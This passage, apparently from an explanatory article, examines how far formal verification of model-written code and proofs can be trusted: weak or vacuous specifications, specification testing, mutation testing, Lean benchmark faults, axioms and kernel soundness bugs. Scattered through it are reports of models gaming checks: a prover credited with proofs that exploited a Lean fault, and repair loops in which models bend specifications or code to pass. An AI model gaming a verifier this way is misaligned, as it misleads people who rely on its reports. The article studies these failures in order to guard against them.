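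The probabilistic model also assumes that the process never returns to an earlier stage. But code can compile and still violate the specification. No sound checker will accept a proof that such code is correct, so the later stages cannot succeed until the code changes. The probabilistic model also treats attempts as independent, but a repair loop shows the language model its earlier mistakes.

Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials confirmed the formula. In these trials, a program drew random numbers from the same four-stage model, without using a language model or a verifier. This took about 0.1 seconds, and the average was close to 4/δ, as it had to be. The researchers acknowledge that tests with real systems are still to come.

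Their formula for setting time limits has a further error. It puts the probability of needing more than k attempts at no more than α(1 − δ)^k, with α calculated from the model. For δ = 0.5 and k = 4, this gives at most 50%. But finishing within four attempts requires four successes in a row, which has a probability of 1/16, so the true probability of needing more is about 94%. A developer would do better to set time limits by measuring how many attempts past tasks took.

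### What a rejection or timeout means

When a sound checker accepts a certificate, the claim is proved, but when it rejects one, the claim may still be true and may even have an easy proof. To show that the program is wrong, a tool has to find an execution that violates the specification. Quokka distinguishes these cases by reporting "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive", and makes no claim about the program when the result is inconclusive.

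Wei and colleagues examined 50 of Quokka's timeouts to find out what had gone wrong:

| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The invariant repeated the assertion, or nearly did | 23 |
| The invariant was true but trivial | 9 |
| The invariant was wrong | 7 |
| The program's assertion was false | 6 |
| The invariant was strong, but the solver still ran out of time | 5 |

Only six of the 50 timeouts involved a program that violated its assertion, so treating every timeout as a bug would have been wrong in the other 44 cases.

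The checker can also cause failures. In 10 of Loopy's 71 failures on the main test set, GPT-4 had supplied a correct and sufficient invariant that Frama-C could not verify. One of these proofs failed because Frama-C lacked rules for the remainder operation. Raising the time limit from 3 to 10 seconds resolved none of Loopy's failures. More time did help Quokka. With GPT-5.2's invariants, it solved 710 programs when given 500 seconds for each and 761 when given 1,200, so at least 51 of the inconclusive results were due to the shorter limit.

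## What a passed check still leaves open

Suppose someone asks a model for a verified sorting function and gets this Dafny method:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires the output to be in ascending order. The method returns an empty list for every input. Dafny correctly accepts it, because an empty list has no two elements out of order and nothing in the specification relates the output to the input.

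The missing condition is `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. A multiset records how often each value occurs, so Dafny now rejects the method. It is easy to get this condition slightly wrong. If it only required the same *set* of values, a function could drop duplicates. For the input 2, 1, 2, the three specifications treat possible outputs like this:

| Output | Ordered | Ordered, same set of values | Ordered, same values equally often |
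|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| 1, 2 | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| 1, 2, 2 | accepted | accepted | accepted |

A specification can also be *vacuous*, meaning it holds whatever the code does. If the method began with `requires |a| < 0`, Dafny would accept any result, because the `ensures` lines only have to hold for inputs that meet the `requires` line, and no list has a negative length.

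Experts can also miss weak specifications. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes one that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. The specification requires every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbids repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it even when the lists share elements. *SpecRL* (2026) describes another weak specification, for finding the largest element of an array, that any sufficiently large number satisfies.

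### Testing a specification on known examples

One remedy is to run the specification itself on inputs and outputs whose status is already known. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, did this for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. A model read each problem in English and wrote a precondition (which inputs are valid) and a postcondition (which outputs are right) for Verus. Their illustration is a search for the first position of k in a sorted array, counting from 0, with −1 as the answer if k is absent:

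| What the specification must do | Example | Fault that the example exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept valid inputs | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Requires each number to be larger than the last |
| Reject invalid inputs | 3, 2, 3 | Checks the array's length but not its order |
| Accept right outputs | k = 24, answer −1 | Allows only answers where k is present |
| Reject wrong outputs | k = 20, answer 3 | Allows any position that holds k |

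For each example, the evaluator uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. If the proof fails, the evaluator compiles the specification into an ordinary function and runs it. Each problem has about 234 examples. Most of the examples that a specification must reject come from "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break one another's solutions.

| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
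|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3 Codex specifications that accepted every correct example also accepted something incorrect. Without the hacks, most of these would have looked faithful. Agarwal and colleagues had comparable coding results for 187 of the problems that the model specified wrongly, and it had written correct Python for 153 of them. The open-weight models' low scores are partly due to a different problem, as many of their specifications did not compile.

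The examples are finite, so a specification that passes them all may still be wrong on other inputs. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) test the code rather than the specification. After Dafny accepts a program, they run it on test cases shared by competitive programmers, to catch programs that passed verification only because their specifications were trivial.

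### When the code is wrong

When developers start verifying a program, they don't yet know whether it is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, reproduced this situation with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs from programming contests. They gave models the problem description and the code, without revealing whether the code was correct, and asked for a specification that Frama-C could check. If the program is incorrect, a specification faithful to the problem description should make the check fail.

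| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed | Wrong share of passes, if half of all programs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |

(The last column applies the formula for accepted programs from the discussion of model judges.)

A sound checker does not guarantee a low rate of false accepts if a model writes the specification. Wang and colleagues classified the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. They had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have improved the results. Their automatic classification also agreed only moderately with human judgement.

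In 111 of the 185 cases in which a wrong program passed, the researchers classified the specification as "misled", meaning that it described what the code did instead of what the problem asked for. In the other 74, the specification was too weak. The researchers also give an example of copying from correct code, in which the task is to count the cells of a rhombus that starts as one cell and grows by all adjacent cells at each step. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition that repeats the formula in the return statement, `2*n*(n-1)+1`, and Frama-C proved it at once. The proof would also have succeeded if the same wrong formula had appeared in both the code and the postcondition. When the model also had the problem description, it defined the count recursively, as the problem does, and Frama-C could not prove that the recursion matches the formula.

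Less informative specifications therefore tend to have higher pass rates. Across the three models, 22.7% of correct programs passed when the model was given only the code, and 18.5% when it was also given the description. A repair loop can add to the problem, because a model can get past a failed check by changing the specification to match the code.

### Testing with altered programs

*Mutation testing* looks for weak specifications. A tool takes a program believed to be correct and makes many copies, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=` or a deleted statement. The verifier checks every copy, or *mutant*, against the original specification. If a mutant passes, either the change had no effect on behaviour or the specification fails to rule out a wrong program. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) counts a specification as complete only if the verifier rejects every mutant.

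A verifier may also reject a mutant for the wrong reason. In the Dafny method that doubles a number, changing `y := y + 2` to `y := y + 3` breaks the loop invariant `y == 2 * (n - x)`. Dafny therefore rejects the mutant even if the `ensures` line is deleted and the method has no postcondition. Running the mutant and testing the postcondition on its output avoids this problem.

Mutation testing can't detect the error in a specification that exactly describes an incorrect program. Such a specification rejects every mutant that behaves differently from the program and gets a perfect score. Known input-output pairs can expose the error because they come from the problem, not the code.

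A simpler precaution is to compare the verified code with the code the developer submitted, and an ordinary text comparison is enough for this. According to *Spec-Harness* (2026), existing methods for generating specifications do not check whether the model has changed the program to fit the specification.

### Errors in translation

Lean benchmarks need a similar translation, from a mathematical problem in words to a formal statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched five of them, including miniF2F and ProofNet, for faults. Their automatic tools checked 13 versions with about 10,000 problems and reported 4,833 possible faults. For 398 of these, the tools also found mechanical evidence, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The counts are not error rates, because the versions overlap and some of the reports without such evidence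 are false alarms.

Some errors come from Lean's conventions. Natural numbers in Lean have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0. The familiar rule a − b + b = a therefore fails for natural numbers when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side is 3. Division by zero also gives 0 instead of an error.

Other statements are vacuous. One problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, concerned the smallest period of a sequence. Its formal version required that no smaller natural number be a period, but there always was one (probably 0, since shifting a sequence by nothing leaves it unchanged). No sequence could meet the conditions, so any conclusion followed from them. Vacuous statements raise a prover's score, while false ones lower it because they have no valid proof.

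A wrongly formalised statement is less dangerous when it is false, because a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory in which three wrongly formalised goals survived several rounds of a model's own review. Each time, the agent kept failing to complete the proof and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person found a counterexample. The library's developers now recommend reviewing every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and checking it again if proof attempts repeatedly fail. However, neither failed proofs nor counterexamples will reveal a statement that is true but doesn't say what its author meant.

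Translation may be even less reliable in other fields. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They rate the certainty of most of their survey's main claims as very low.

### Assumptions left in the proof

A proof can also depend on something unproved. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. If any of those lemmas has an unfinished proof, the list includes `sorryAx`. Most ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

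*Keel* (2026) is a useful example of how to report the assumptions behind a proof. It describes a verified proof checker designed to run inside the Linux kernel, whose developers used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to write the proofs. The paper states that the theorems about the checker depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the link to the C code uses two more, about external functions and inline assembly. Readers can then decide whether to accept those two.

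The list of axioms can also show that a proof relies on other software. Some Lean proofs use compiled code for a calculation, so a fault in the compiler could let a false theorem pass. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking an implausibly short proof of that theorem as checked. The fault was outside the kernel, and listing the axioms showed that the proof also relied on the compiler.

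Models have also passed checks without proving the intended claim. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three such proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The proofs relied on a fault in Lean that its developers have since fixed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use patched versions of Lean, inspect the list of axioms and restrict the proof methods they accept.

The list does not include assumptions in the theorem's own statement. If a theorem begins "assume that the input is sorted", Lean treats this as part of the claim, so only someone who reads the claim will notice it.

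### What the formal model omits

Dafny's proof of the doubling method is valid for integers of unlimited size, but it doesn't cover a copy of the loop in C that uses signed 32-bit integers. The C version fails at n = 1,073,741,824, because twice that number is one more than the largest value the variable can hold.

A larger example is zlib, a widely used compression library. According to Lean (2026), an AI system converted it to Lean, passed its test suite and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data within a size limit. A program that only copied its input would also satisfy this theorem, so evidence that the program produces proper zlib files has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests.

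*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing a verified zlib implementation and finding a buffer overflow. The overflow was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A separate bug, which could exhaust the computer's memory, was in an archive parser that nobody had verified.

Even a few lines of code outside the proof can make a program report the opposite of what it decided. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a proof checker whose decisions he had verified but whose final output he had not. When he deliberately swapped the program's two exit calls, the altered checker still passed verification, then printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. He has since extended the proof to cover which exit the program takes.

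Verifiers can introduce such gaps themselves when they translate a program into logic. *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers (Extended Version)* (2026) traces reported soundness bugs in the verifiers Prusti, VerCors and Nagini to this translation. In one of these bugs, VerCors gave two integer types of different sizes the same representation.

### Faults in the tools

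The *trusted computing base* is all the software that must work correctly for a passed check to be reliable. In a proof assistant, it is mainly the kernel. Verus has a larger one, which includes the SMT solver Z3 and the code that translates the program into logic.

Researchers have found soundness faults at every level. Philipp reports them in three proof checkers and five solvers. Four of the solvers, including Z3, wrongly reported that a problem had no solution, and the fifth produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one in its input. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a fault in another major solver. The Rust compiler has similar problems. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026) notes that 22 of 301 bugs in an earlier collection made the compiler accept programs it should have rejected, and that existing testing tools had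 found no bugs of that kind.

Lean's kernel had several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026. Lean (2026) fixed one on 22 July that a user had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A false, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, revealed another. The developers had a fix one hour after receiving the report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness issues that OpenAI had found by adversarial testing with AI.

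It is less clear how often such faults affect ordinary work. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) reports testing Boogie, the verifier that Dafny relies on, with 3 million generated programs. Boogie never accepted a wrong one. By the 3/n rule, this supports at best an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, and only for programs like those tested. According to the study, solver bugs tend to need specially built inputs, which random generation is unlikely to produce. Someone writing an honest proof is probably also unlikely to trigger such a bug. The risk is greater with a model that makes thousands of attempts and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts one, since it may find an input that no honest user would write.

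### Rechecking with an independent kernel

A second kernel, written separately, can recheck a finished proof. Lean has several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. A false proof passes both checks only if it exploits a fault in each kernel.

In the Collatz case, the second kernel, nanoda, did not have the same fault as the main kernel, according to the Lean (2026) release notes of 28 July. However, the person who discovered that fault also showed that a single proof could exploit it together with an unrelated fault in nanoda. A second kernel therefore protects well against accidents but less well against someone deliberately searching for faults. Lean's developers advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both kernels.

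An SMT solver's answer of "no counterexample" comes without evidence. Philipp extended Z3 to write a certificate for this answer, which a small checker can replay without searching. For example, no values of x and y satisfy all of "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The certificate shows that the first two imply x, and that x contradicts the last two. His checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers from 20 Rust packages, although these packages contained only his own examples and the checkers' code.

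AI agents wrote all the code and proofs in this project, so Philipp also tested its defences by planting faults. The verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools meant to enforce the process let some through in six places, which he then fixed. Each program comes with a list of what a user still has to trust, including the Isabelle kernel, parts of Verus, the Rust compiler, the parsers that read input files, and the human review of the specifications.

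### Human review, and where models come back in

The reviewer has to read the theorem and every definition it depends on, but not the proof. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out, if integer multiplication is defined incorrectly, a theorem that uses the definition is not about integer multiplication. Philipp's process locks a specification after review so that the agents writing the code cannot change it.

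Careful reviewers make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a ProofNet statement about linear maps for omitting the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which they consider essential. But the statement is true without it, because in Lean's logic every subspace of a vector space has a complement. The formal version is just more general than the textbook's. Reviewers therefore benefit from concrete tests as well as from reading.

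Most of these remedies leave the decision to a conventional program or a person, but each has a point where a model's judgment can return:

| Remedy | What decides | How a model's judgment can return |
|---|---|---|
| Altered programs | The verifier, or a test run | A model dismisses a surviving mutant as harmless |
| Known input-output pairs | Running the specification | A model supplies the expected outputs |
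| List of assumptions | A conventional program | A model decides that an assumption is acceptable |
| Independent kernel | The second kernel | It does not, as long as a person or a script reads the verdict |
| Review of the specification | A person | A model reviews or summarises the specification in the person's place |

The last row matters most because users may ask a model whether a specification matches its description. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. A user who relies on such a judgement is trusting a model again, and the proof does not rule out an error in that judgement.

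Models can still help reviewers without anyone having to trust them. In Philipp's process, agents search each specification for counterexamples, which become permanent tests. If an agent reports that a sorting specification accepts the empty list for the input 2, 1, 2, anyone can confirm this by running the specification. Reviewers can't check a report of no counterexamples this way, so they can judge it only by how reliably the agent has found existing faults before.
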